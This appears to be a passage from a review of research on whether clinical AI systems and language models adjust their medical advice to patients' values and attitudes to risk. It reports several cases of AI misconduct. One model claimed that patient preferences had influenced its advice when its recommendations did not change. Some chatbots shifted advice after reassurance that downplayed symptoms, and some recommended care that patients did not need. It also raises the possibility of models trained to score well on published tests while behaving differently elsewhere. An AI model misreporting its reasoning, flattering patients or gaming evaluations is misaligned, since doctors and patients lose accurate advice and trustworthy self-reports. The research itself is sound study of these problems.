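Basu calculates a sensitivity index by dividing the average shift by 4, the largest possible shift. The index ranged from 0.13 for Gemini to 0.27 for DeepSeek, which means the average shift was 13% to 27% of the maximum. The paper's text gives 3% to 7%, which does not follow from its figures. The share of statements that moved the score in the expected direction ranged from 0.625 to 1.0.

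Basu calls the shifts modest, but the index understates how responsive the models were. It averages over 12 statements, and four of them, such as a wish to hear all the options, gave no reason to expect more or less aggressive treatment. A model also scores low if its default already suits the patient. For the risk-tolerant patient, all the models ended at 4.0, but GPT-5.2 moved only half a point because it started at 3.5, while Claude and Gemini started at 2.0 and moved two points. If the ratings are comparable, the models' advice differs quite a lot until the patient states a clear attitude to risk, and is then much the same.

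Whenever Claude or Gemini failed to move as expected, its score stayed the same rather than moving in the wrong direction. Claude's score did not change for a patient who needed a cheaper treatment or for one who wanted natural remedies first, but it started at 2 on a scale with a minimum of 1, so it had little room to become more conservative.

Basu was most concerned about the models' self-reports. In every trial with a preference, all four models reported acknowledging it. Three also reported every time that it had influenced the recommendation, and DeepSeek did so 95% of the time. Basu had instructed the models to take preferences into account explicitly, so the 100% rates are unsurprising. However, Claude reported an influence even for the four preference statements that left its score unchanged. Those preferences may have changed something else, such as how simple the plan was, but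 a doctor still can't use the model's self-report to judge how much a preference counted.

These results come from two cases and one run of each combination. DeepSeek and Gemini each gave a readable answer to the risk-tolerant patient in only one of the two cases. The models produced the ratings themselves and no clinician checked them, so one model's 4 could describe the same treatment as another's 3. There is also no benchmark for how far the advice *should* have moved. A patient with chest discomfort may need the same urgent tests however they feel about risk. Basu calls the study a pilot and plans another with 20 to 30 cases and a panel of clinicians.

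### Six changes to the prompt

Basu then tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive, using only the patient with chest discomfort:

| Change to the prompt | Sensitivity | Moved as expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values before recommending | 0.146 | 4 of 8 |
| Score each option on several criteria | 0.229 | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what would change if the patient had the opposite values | 0.229 | 4 of 8 |
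| Give examples of how values should shift the advice | 0.229 | 4 of 8 |
| Have a second prompt check the advice as an ethics auditor | 0.167 | 4 of 8 |
| Have the model report its own default leanings first | 0.229 | 5 of 8 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the two best methods gained only one statement out of eight. The ethics auditor could not help because Basu recorded its comments without sending them back to the model. Asking the model to list the patient's values made it slightly less responsive, which is another reason not to treat acknowledging those values as evidence that they influenced the recommendation. Scoring the options on several criteria resembles the exercise that worked best in decision aids, so it may deserve a larger trial. The last method borrows from a proposal for labels that disclose a model's values.

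### Inferring values from choices

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, inferred models' values from their choices. Their test, VALUEPRISM, has 50 dilemmas with two defensible options each. In one, the parents of a very premature baby with severe bleeding in the brain want life support to continue, while several clinicians worry that the treatment is out of proportion to what it can achieve. The options are to continue intensive care or to remove the breathing tube and give comfort care. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases. Physicians reviewed 110 of them, rejected 60 and edited about half of the rest.

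Twelve models answered each case ten times in January 2026, and 25 American physicians answered each case once. Chandak and colleagues describe every option by its effect on four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness to everyone). An option scores +1 if it promotes a principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's score from the first's gives a difference, D, for each principle. The researchers then find the weights, w, that best predict the choices:

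log-odds of choosing option 1 = w(autonomy) × D(autonomy) + w(beneficence) × D(beneficence) + w(nonmaleficence) × D(nonmaleficence) + w(justice) × D(justice)

Suppose option 1 follows a patient's wishes but causes harm, and option 2 does the reverse. Option 1's score minus option 2's is +2 for autonomy and −2 for nonmaleficence. If a model's weights are 0.6 for autonomy and 0.1 for nonmaleficence, the log-odds of choosing option 1 are 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, so the model should choose it about 73% of the time.

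A final step turns the four weights into shares that add up to 100%. This step magnifies differences, so in the example, autonomy's share would be nearly seven times that of nonmaleficence. A small share therefore does not mean a model almost ignores the principle.

On a typical case, the physicians split about 18 to 7. In about 80% of cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. This consistency isn't a fault in itself. A physician asked the same question ten times might also be consistent, and few patients would want advice that changed each time they asked.

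The models' priorities differed more from the physicians' than the headline result suggests. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of distances from the physicians' pooled profile that covered 95% of individual physicians. But all 12 gave autonomy a smaller share than the physicians did as a group (44%). The four models outside that range (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave it 6% to 13%. Gemini 3 Pro gave it the largest share of any model, 31%, but 17 of the 25 physicians gave it more. Six models gave autonomy a smaller share than any physician did.

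The shares depend on how people classify the options, and eight physicians who repeated the classification agreed with one another only 59% of the time. Using their labels changed the top principle for half the models but largely preserved the order of the models by distance from the physicians. Under a second statistical method, the same four models were outliers, and four more were probably outside the physicians' range. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, and a model that matched them might still not match patients, who often weigh outcomes differently.

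In VALUEPRISM, Chandak and colleagues also reversed the meaning of value-laden phrases in the cases, for instance by having a patient prefer the other treatment. Three models departed from their usual recommendation in 23% of these trials, compared with 3% when they saw the original case again and less than 9% when the phrases were reworded without changing their meaning. The models were clearly responding to the content, but most recommendations stayed the same. Some phrases concerned other matters, such as fairness to other patients, so the 23% isn't a direct measure of deference to the patient's wishes.

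Physicians and models can also agree overall while weighing particular outcomes differently. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models to compare blood sugar records from simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones with an index based on clinicians' judgements, but they still sometimes differed from it on how bad mildly low blood sugar is compared with mildly high blood sugar. Patients might also disagree about this, depending on whether they fear fainting or long-term damage more.

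### One model's priorities for every patient

If 1,000 patients faced a typical VALUEPRISM dilemma and each saw a physician like those on the panel, about 720 would hear one recommendation and 280 the other. If they all consulted the same model, nearly all would hear the same recommendation. Chandak and colleagues call this a deployment monoculture. The 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, but patients don't benefit from that variety if their hospital or phone offers only one model.

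Many people could be affected. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, which found that 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

But variety among doctors is a poor substitute for deference. The 280 patients who hear the minority recommendation hear it because of the doctor they happened to see, and it may not suit them. Variety helps mainly when patients can seek a second opinion. They would rarely get one by asking the same model again, though they might by asking a different model. Chandak and colleagues discuss a jury of several models, but someone would have to choose its members and decide how to count their votes, and those choices would again affect whose values prevailed.

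A developer can also change the advice for everyone by updating the model. Chandak and colleagues repeated the test in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 92% of the cases, up from 80% with GPT-5.2. Autonomy's share rose from 6% to 12%, just inside the physicians' range, while the share for justice fell from 14% to 6%. The usual recommendation changed in 6 of the 50 cases. A patient who asked about one of those six cases before and after the update would have received opposite advice, although nothing about the patient or the evidence had changed.

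### How readily chatbots send people to a doctor

VALUEPRISM measures ethical priorities, which are only loosely related to caution. Triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care, is closer to the treatment threshold. A chatbot with a low threshold sends many people to a doctor needlessly, while one with a high threshold leaves some ill people at home. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found this trade-off in mental health, where chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more.

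Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on conversations in which a patient reveals information in stages. At 146 points in the test the patient needed professional care, and at 123 points they did not, or not until the model had asked for more information. With a brief instruction to be safe and action-oriented, the models made very different errors:

| Model | Failed to recommend needed care (of 146) | Recommended care needlessly or too soon (of 123) |
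|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 | 43 |
| Gemini Pro | 93 | 18 |

Using GPT-5.5 instead of Gemini Pro would avoid 85 missed referrals but add 52 unnecessary ones. Only someone who considered an unnecessary referral more than 1.6 times as bad as a missed one should prefer Gemini Pro, and few patients would. The trade-off between Claude Haiku and Claude Opus is more even, with Haiku missing 19 more referrals and making 16 fewer unnecessary ones. The models also differ in accuracy, not just caution. Claude Opus made slightly fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-5.5, so on these figures it would be the better choice whatever the patient's preferences.

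The same safety instruction had opposite effects on Claude Opus and Claude Haiku. For Opus, the rate of missed care fell from 29% to 5% and the rate of unnecessary care rose from 34% to 48%. For Haiku, missed care rose from 6% to 18% and unnecessary care fell from 62% to 35%. Developers therefore cannot assume that asking for safety in the prompt will make a model more cautious.

The test's design may have affected some of these figures. Hua and colleagues limited answers to about 225 words, which could have cut off a recommendation that came late in a long answer. GPT-5.5 also helped write the cases and classified every model's answers, although two human reviewers agreed with 85% and 95% of the classifications they checked.

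The models did worst on cases with too little information. Even with the instruction, they responded with a request for more information in only a third of the cases where that was the right response. A chatbot that recommends care before it has information about the symptoms probably also lacks information about how the patient feels about risk.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers ran each in 16 versions. In the emergencies with one correct answer, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to hospital at once, in 33 of 64 responses. For people who could safely stay at home, it recommended seeing a doctor in 83 of 128 responses. No single threshold can explain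 both errors, since a system that was simply too cautious or too bold would have made only one of them. ChatGPT Health made both because its answers clustered around the middle levels of urgency.

The 52% failure rate for emergencies comes from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check with strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, the system never underestimated the urgency. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the design of such tests also affects the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the system choose one of four levels of urgency, whereas in normal use it could explain what would make the case more urgent.

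ChatGPT Health's attitude to risk is easier to see in the borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. It recommended the less urgent one 61% of the time. When the options were going to hospital now or seeing a doctor within 48 hours, it recommended the 48-hour option 73% of the time. Both answers were medically acceptable, so the choice could reasonably have depended on how cautious the patient wanted to be.

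More recent models did better in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested them on breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated urgency in 5% of responses and overestimated it in 5%, compared with 9% and 7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13% and 7% for Grok 4.1. But all three underestimated urgency more often in high-risk cases, at rates of 8%, 16% and 22% respectively.

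### When agreeing with the patient is an error

A model that changes its advice after hearing from a patient may be deferring to the patient's values, or it may be agreeing with a mistaken claim, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The threshold formula separates the two because a preference should change the threshold, while a factual claim should change the probability of disease only to the extent that it is good evidence.

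The 3-to-1 patient's threshold was 0.25 because of how much they minded the side effects. If their probability of disease is 0.18, a model that advises against treatment is deferring to their values. The same probability would favor treating the 9-to-1 patient, whose threshold is 0.10. But if that patient insists that they feel fine and can't be ill, and the model lowers the probability to 0.08 to agree with them even though their claim is weak evidence, it will also advise against treatment, which goes against the patient's own values.

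Ramaswamy and colleagues ran a similar test, in which family or friends played down the symptoms in some versions of the cases. This reassurance raised the share of responses with changed advice from 3% to 13% in borderline cases, but had no significant effect in clear ones. The pattern only partly fits sycophancy. Of all 40 changes, including those that happened without reassurance, only 21 were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the changes that followed reassurance stayed within what physicians considered acceptable.

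Other versions mentioned obstacles such as insurance, transport or work. These had no significant effect, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Such obstacles shouldn't change the recommendation in an emergency, since a patient with a failing airway needs a hospital whether or not they can take time off. In a borderline case, though, they are a legitimate reason for a patient to wait, whereas a friend's reassurance may be a poor one.

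Normal test results could be falsely reassuring too. In one case, a patient reported suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line message in all 16 versions without test results, but in none of the 16 that included normal blood tests, which don't measure suicide risk.

Basu's experiment cannot distinguish deference from sycophancy, because it counts any movement in the expected direction as agreement with the patient. For example, the statement about natural remedies moved DeepSeek by 2 points and GPT-5.2 by 1.5 but did not move Claude, and Basu scores Claude's result as a failure. If the patient dislikes taking drugs and understands what refusing them would mean, Claude should have moved. But if the patient wrongly believes that herbs will cure a heart condition, the better response is to correct the belief and then ask again what they want. A tester could tell deference from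 sycophancy by recording the model's estimate of each treatment's chance of success before and after the patient speaks, since a dislike of drugs should not change those estimates.

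## Building a patient's risk attitude into an algorithm

A patient can tell a language model how they feel about risk, but cannot control how much the statement counts. Researchers can estimate a model's weighting afterwards. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then work out which costs would best explain both. An algorithm that calculates its recommendation from a formula can instead take the patient's preference as a separate input. The simplest formulas include only a cut-off or outcome weights, so a developer has to extend them before risk attitude can affect the advice separately.

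### A fixed reward, a cut-off and a weight

Software that learns from past treatments needs a reward, a number for how good each result was. The AI Clinician, a 2018 research system for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), learned from intensive-care records how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to recommend. Its developers set the reward at +100 if the patient survived and −100 if they died. Apart from a small discount for delay, maximising the average reward means maximising the chance of survival. The same reward applied to everyone, including patients who would rather die than survive with a severe disability.

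An adjustable cut-off, like the one Birch and colleagues proposed for breast screening, lets the patient set one number. If a woman sets it by saying at what risk of cancer she would want a biopsy, it reflects both her outcome weights and her risk attitude. But it applies only to that decision, so it can't help her choose between three cancer drugs.

A weight between benefit and harm can cover many decisions. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, use one for chronic illnesses, where doctors choose a treatment, see how it goes and choose again. They score each treatment as

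U = Φ(H) × F + (1 − Φ(H)) × S

where F is efficacy, S is safety and H is the patient's preference. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any value of H into a weight between 0 and 1. Zhong and Wang call S toxicity, but the formula adds it to the score, so a higher S has to mean a safer result.

Suppose treatment A has an efficacy score (F) of 0.8 and a safety score (S) of 0.4, while treatment B has an F of 0.6 and an S of 0.7. A patient with an H of 0 gives efficacy and safety equal weight, so A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.65. A patient with an H of 1 gives efficacy a weight of 0.84, so A scores 0.74 and B scores 0.62. The algorithm would therefore recommend B to the first patient and A to the second. The recommendation switches from B to A when the weight on efficacy passes 0.6, at an H of about 0.25.

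Patients don't know their own H, so Zhong and Wang estimate it from a questionnaire. For a yes-or-no question, they assume that

log-odds of answering yes = α₀ + α₁ × H

and estimate the two α values for each question from everyone's answers. A question with a large α₁ separates patients well. For one question in their simulations, the share answering yes rises from 16% at an H of −1 to 99% at an H of 1. For another it only rises from 56% to 64%, so the answer says little about what the patient wants.

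### How well APP-RL works

APP-RL uses the estimated preferences to score how past patients fared, then looks for a rule that would have produced higher scores. It starts with the last treatment decision and builds a decision tree, which repeatedly splits patients into groups and assigns each group a treatment. It then does the same for the previous decision, assuming that patients will get the best available treatment later. Since each patient received only one treatment at each stage, the method has to estimate how they would have done on the others. It does this by combining a model of the outcomes with a model of how doctors chose treatments, and only one of the two has to be right. It assumes that the records include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

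Zhong and Wang tested APP-RL on simulated patients who answered ten questions each:

| Simulated decision | Patients in the data | Given the right treatment at every stage |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, two treatments | 300 | 87% |
| One stage, two treatments | 1,000 | 97% |
| One stage, three treatments | 1,000 | 97% |
| Two stages, three treatments each, right rule is a tree | 1,000 | 90–92% |
| Two stages, three treatments each, right rule is not a tree | 1,000 | 82–83% |

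The one-stage figures come from the version with evenly spread preferences. An earlier method by Butler and colleagues, which handles only two treatments and one stage, found the right treatment for 71% of patients with data on 300 patients and 77% with data on 1,000. The comparison favours APP-RL because the right rule was a tree. Zhong and Wang also report that over 85% of patients in the two-stage tests would have done better with APP-RL's choices than with the treatments they received. But those treatments were easy to improve on, because the simulation had assigned them partly at random, without aiming for the best one.

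The tests have a more serious limitation for anyone interested in deference. In the one-stage simulations, Zhong and Wang generated the outcomes so that the right treatment depended only on a patient's characteristics, which meant it was the same for two patients with the same characteristics but opposite preferences. The trees also split patients by characteristics, not by questionnaire answers, so both patients would get the same treatment. Preferences have more influence at the second stage, where the tree can use how well the first treatment turned out, measured by the patient's own weighting.

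A developer who wanted to treat the two patients differently could let the tree split on H. The developer could instead estimate F and S for each treatment and apply each patient's own weight, as in the example with treatments A and B.

### Adding an attitude to chance

Even with that change, the formula would represent outcome weights, not risk attitude. Suppose a third treatment has the same efficacy as B, but a 70% chance of a safety score of 1 and a 30% chance of a score of 0. Its average safety equals B's 0.7, so the two treatments score equally for every value of H, although a cautious patient would prefer B. Raising the weight on safety would leave them tied and would make the software give up efficacy to avoid mild, certain side effects.

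A fuller approach gives each outcome its own utility and applies a separate risk function to the probabilities. Suppose a patient with sepsis has two options. Option X offers a 70% chance of full recovery and a 30% chance of death. Option Y offers a 30% chance of full recovery, a 60% chance of survival with a severe disability and a 10% chance of death. The options score as follows, with death at 0 and full recovery at 1 in every row but the first:

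| How the software scores an option | X | Y | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 for survival, −100 for death | 40 | 80 | Y |
| Expected utility, disability at 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.78 | Y |
| Expected utility, disability at 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.66 | X |
| Disability at 0.6, risk function r(p) = p² | 0.49 | 0.52 | Y |
| Disability at 0.6, half the average and half the worst fifth | 0.35 | 0.48 | Y |
| Disability at 0.6, half the average and half the worst tenth | 0.35 | 0.33 | X |

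Using the survival reward leads to Y for every patient. With a full utility function, the advice depends on how the patient rates life with the disability, and changes at a rating of about 0.67. A patient who rates life with the disability at 0.6 should choose X if they are risk-neutral but Y if they are cautious, because Y has the lower chance of death.

The last two rows use a penalty on bad tails, a method common in finance. The software combines a treatment's average utility across all cases with its average utility in the worst cases. This is also a risk function, made of two straight lines instead of a curve. It is easy to explain, but the developer has to decide what share of cases counts as the worst. In the worst fifth, everyone on X dies and half the patients on Y survive. In the worst tenth, everyone dies on either option, so the penalty no longer favours Y. Few patients could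 say which share matters to them, and a developer who chose it for them would be choosing part of their risk attitude.

Adding a risk function to the AI Clinician's reward would not have changed a choice like this. When there are only two outcomes, any risk function that rises with probability ranks the option with the better chance of survival higher. The developer would first have to distinguish surviving in good health from surviving with a disability.

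### Sorting patients with a few questions

A full utility function requires a value for every outcome, and asking a patient for all of them takes a long time. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998) looked for a faster method in prenatal testing. Their model covered Down's syndrome and two tests for it, both of which can cause a miscarriage. Its 22 outcomes combined events such as a test, a miscarriage and a later pregnancy. They had complete utilities for 55 women from an earlier study.

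They grouped the women by the advice that suited them. For any two women's utilities and a given age, they calculated the best testing plan for each, then asked how much one woman would lose by following the other's plan:

Utility loss = expected utility of her own best plan − expected utility of the other woman's best plan

Both terms use her own utilities, so two women can rate the outcomes very differently and still have a utility loss of zero if the same plan is best for both. The model allowed 18 plans, but at each age Chajewska and colleagues considered, the women fell into just four groups, with no utility loss within any group. One plan suited women who were relatively unworried about having a child with Down's syndrome, and another suited those who were most worried about it. A third was best for women who feared having a child with Down's syndrome and aborting a healthy fetus equally.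 The last suited a woman who greatly feared aborting a healthy fetus and badly wanted to know early. They describe some of these differences as risk aversion, but their model maximises expected utility, so it treats them all as outcome weights.

To place a new patient in a group, the researchers built a decision tree of yes-or-no questions. Some ask whether she prefers one outcome to another. Others ask whether she prefers an outcome to a gamble that offers a fixed chance of the best outcome and otherwise ends in her death. Both kinds are easier to answer than a full standard gamble, which requires her to name the probability at which she can't decide between the outcome and the gamble. The tree for teenagers needed at most six answers and the one for 45-year-olds at most five. Down's syndrome is rare in teenagers' pregnancies, so only extreme views about it justified any test. For 45-year-olds,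 attitudes to miscarriage and abortion mattered more.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the trees on utilities that women had already given, so they did not test how consistently women would answer the short questions. The database also covered only 55 women, and a woman unlike any of them would still be placed in one of their groups. Errors were larger for 45-year-olds than for younger women, probably because small changes in the older women's utilities were more likely to change the best plan.

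The researchers chose each question by how much it would reduce uncertainty about which group a woman belonged to. A developer could instead calculate how much the answer is likely to improve her treatment. Suppose a patient considering treatments A and B is equally likely to have an H of 0 or 1. Without a question, A is the better choice, with an average score of 0.668 compared with 0.633 for B. A question that always revealed H would raise the average by 0.025, to 0.693, because patients with an H of 0 would get B instead.

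If the answer identified the right H only 80% of the time, the question would be worth 0.008. At 60% it would be worth nothing, because A would still be the better choice whatever the patient said. The developer can compare these gains with the time and distress the question would cause. A question may not be worth asking if every plausible answer leads to the same treatment, even if it reveals a lot about the patient.

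In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 received a sample of a person's answers from a discrete choice experiment and predicted the rest. Its accuracy was 53% with five sample answers and 64% with ten, then levelled off. It did better when the treatments differed more noticeably, but those are probably the choices patients need the least help with.

Software can also choose each question based on earlier answers. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) does this for comparisons between treatment results, using Parkinson's disease as its example. It focuses the questions on the population the treatment is for, and warns that the resulting preferences may be less accurate for groups that are rare in that population. In the test, a simulated clinician answered the questions, and no real doctors or patients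 were involved.

### Patients who cannot answer

None of these questions help with a patient who is in a coma and has left no instructions. Most US states direct doctors to ask a surrogate, usually a relative, who should decide as the patient would have decided. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates do this. Patients said what they would want in hypothetical situations, and 2,595 surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Those the patient had chosen did no better than the default next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who hadn't. Several studies found that doctors did even worse.

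Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. The rule predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%, though these scenarios were probably easier than average.

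The rule applies one treatment threshold to everyone. By the threshold formula, a cut-off of 1% implies that a missed recovery is 99 times as bad as keeping someone alive who will never recover. The rule also predicts that nobody wants life support in a permanent coma. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want it, so the rule would be wrong about many of the others.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a more detailed patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted large surveys to record people's treatment preferences along with their age, education, religion, health, values and relevant experiences. A statistical model could then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would probably want.

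In *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?*, McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues (2020) show how this might work with an imaginary program called CareDecider. A woman is in a coma after a car accident and has almost no chance of cognitive recovery. She once told the program that she is strongly religious, and 97% of strongly religious users want life support in all circumstances. Partly for that reason, CareDecider reports with 94% confidence that she would want it too.

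Critics object that such a prediction does not respect the woman's autonomy even if it is correct. Marchegiani, in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, says that treatment decisions should reflect the patient's own values instead of broad correlations across a population. The objection is strongest for characteristics that people don't choose, such as age or race. It is weaker for the woman's religion, which is one of her own values, although she might still be among the 3% who disagree with the rest.

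In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a version based on the individual patient. It would use a language model further trained on material by or about the patient, which could include emails, health records and interviews. The model could also give reasons for its prediction, which the family could check. In one example, it cites a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in a state like that of a friend's father after a stroke.

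Nobody had built and tested this full version by April 2026, when Earp and colleagues answered critics of their proposal in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. One criticism was that a language model might fall back on the most common view in its original training data, which would bring back group averages in a form that is harder to notice. Earp and colleagues reply that the strength of this effect depends on how developers train the model further, and that only experiments can settle the question. Other critics doubt that social media posts reveal what people really value. Earp and colleagues point out that people may also try to make a good impression when they fill in an advance directive, and suggest letting patients choose which data to include. They also mention a proposal to have the predictor draft an advance directive that the patient can correct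 while still able to. This seems the best answer to the autonomy objection, because the patient would approve the result.

The closest test so far used a simpler kind of machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Of its three models, one used demographic data, one used information that health records are likely to contain, and one added the person's other preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy. Two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the proposal by Earp and colleagues.

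An accuracy of 70.6% is hard to interpret without knowing how many people wanted resuscitation. If 70% of a group want it, a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 70% of the time. The comparison with partners is more informative, since partners could also guess the majority view. Partners are also often too confident. In *I Wish I Knew*, which used the same survey in Switzerland, more than 80% of 667 older adults felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share who were right ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question.

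These predictors also reveal little about risk attitude. A prediction that someone wants resuscitation doesn't show whether they would want it with a 2% chance of recovery or only with a 20% chance. To find out, researchers would have to ask people about the same treatment at several odds of recovery.

McElfresh and colleagues also imagine a program called PrefList, which uses the same kind of model only to choose questions. For example, a man whose lung cancer is in remission gets extra questions about what he would want if he had a year or a month to live. His doctors later see his answers but no prediction. This lets patients state their own preferences, but a model trained mostly on older white men might choose uninformative questions for everyone else, and doctors would have no prediction to alert them to the problem.

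### Preferences that change

All these methods assume that a patient's answers reflect something fairly stable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and some pairs came up repeatedly with the details reordered. In the larger study, the 82 participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about the pair, and 86% to 88% of the time when the pair divided people. Answers were less stable when participants found the choice difficult.

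Participants were deciding about other people's treatment, so patients might be more consistent about their own. If they are not, even a predictor that always identified someone's usual answer to a difficult question would match a single reply only about 86% of the time. Asking people to confirm a choice may not help much. In the larger study, a message told participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back, but they went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

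This is awkward for a recommender, because patients' preferences matter most in difficult choices. But a choice can be difficult because the options are about equally good for the patient, in which case choosing the wrong one does little harm. It is more dangerous to use one unstable answer to estimate a weight or a risk function that then affects many later decisions. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found evidence of this problem, since models of the same person made significantly different predictions.

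People also change their answers for good reasons. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, a study of care-planning agents, 9 of 15 participants revised at least one preference while working through five scenarios. After the fourth, one participant lowered the settings for pain and cost trade-offs from 5 to 1, explaining that resuscitation would be a burdensome way to prolong life. Participants' lifestyle preferences stayed the same, while their goals of care and views on pain and cost varied more. An algorithm that averaged the first answer with the last would give weight to an opinion the participant had considered and rejected.

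A patient's risk tolerance can also change with their circumstances. Zhong and Wang describe a student with epilepsy who avoids drugs that dull the mind, accepting a higher risk of seizures and therefore giving up driving. After moving to the suburbs, where driving matters more, the same person might choose the drugs. APP-RL allows for this by using a new questionnaire at each stage of treatment.

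A patient who has lost capacity cannot answer a new questionnaire. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. A predictor trained on what a patient said two years ago could miss such a change, and so could a relative who remembers the same conversation.

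## How a recommender could show its assumptions and defer to the patient

Questionnaires and predictors will sometimes get a patient's preferences wrong, and many patients will never have access to either, so a recommender still has to make some assumption about how the patient weighs risks. Doctors and patients can correct a wrong assumption only if they know what it is, so the developer should disclose it, either once for the whole system or beside each recommendation.

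### A label for the whole system

*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a 2026 paper in NEJM AI, proposes a "Values In the Model" label for clinical AI. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* attributes the proposal to a group led by Isaac Kohane. Their example is a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that charges for each procedure recommends an MRI to rule out rare but serious causes, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and trying physical therapy. Both answers are medically defensible, and a doctor who sees only one cannot detect the incentive behind it.

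For part of the label, developers would declare whether they built the system to serve a particular viewpoint, such as a hospital's interest in fees. The rest would come from tests, including whether the system leans towards aggressive or conservative treatment and whether it puts a patient's autonomy ahead of preventing harm. Basu notes that the label separates *allocative* values, which concern money and shared resources, from *individual-care* values, which include risk tolerance and the weight on quality of life.

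The tests would use a large library of cases with no single right answer. In one, a young woman in hospital with heart complications of anorexia refuses food supplements, and her doctors must decide whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Clinicians split 47% to 53%, with the majority prioritizing the prevention of harm, and 14 language models also gave differing answers. Kohane's group would present such cases to patients, insurers, ethicists and others as well as clinicians, then compare each system's choices with those of each group. A hospital might learn that a system usually makes the choice that most insurers favor and most patients oppose. VALUEPRISM, the closest existing test, compares systems only with physicians.

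One objection is that a system's values vary by specialty. Basu found that GPT-5.2's default advice scored 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, and concluded that each field needs its own label. With one case per field, the difference may come from the cases rather than the specialties. Separate labels would also need far more cases. If a system recommends what most patients prefer in 60% of 50 cases, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. With 10 cases per specialty, it is about 30 points, which is too wide to tell most systems apart.

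Labels can also go out of date. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, advise readers to treat each model's VALUEPRISM profile as specific to one version. A hospital can also change a model's priorities with a few lines of instructions, so the label would have to describe the product as installed. It should probably report choices on recognisable cases and avoid claims such as "puts autonomy first", because such rankings can depend on how the options are classified. When physicians reclassified the options in VALUEPRISM, only 2 of the 12 models kept the same full ranking of the four ethical principles.

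Test cases may leak into training data. Chandak and colleagues have published their cases and the models' answers, which would let a developer train a model to give popular answers on the test and behave differently elsewhere. Kohane's group suggests replacing the cases periodically and also using MEDLOG, a proposed system for logging what clinical AI does with real patients. Logs seem the better safeguard, because a developer cannot know in advance which patients will turn up.

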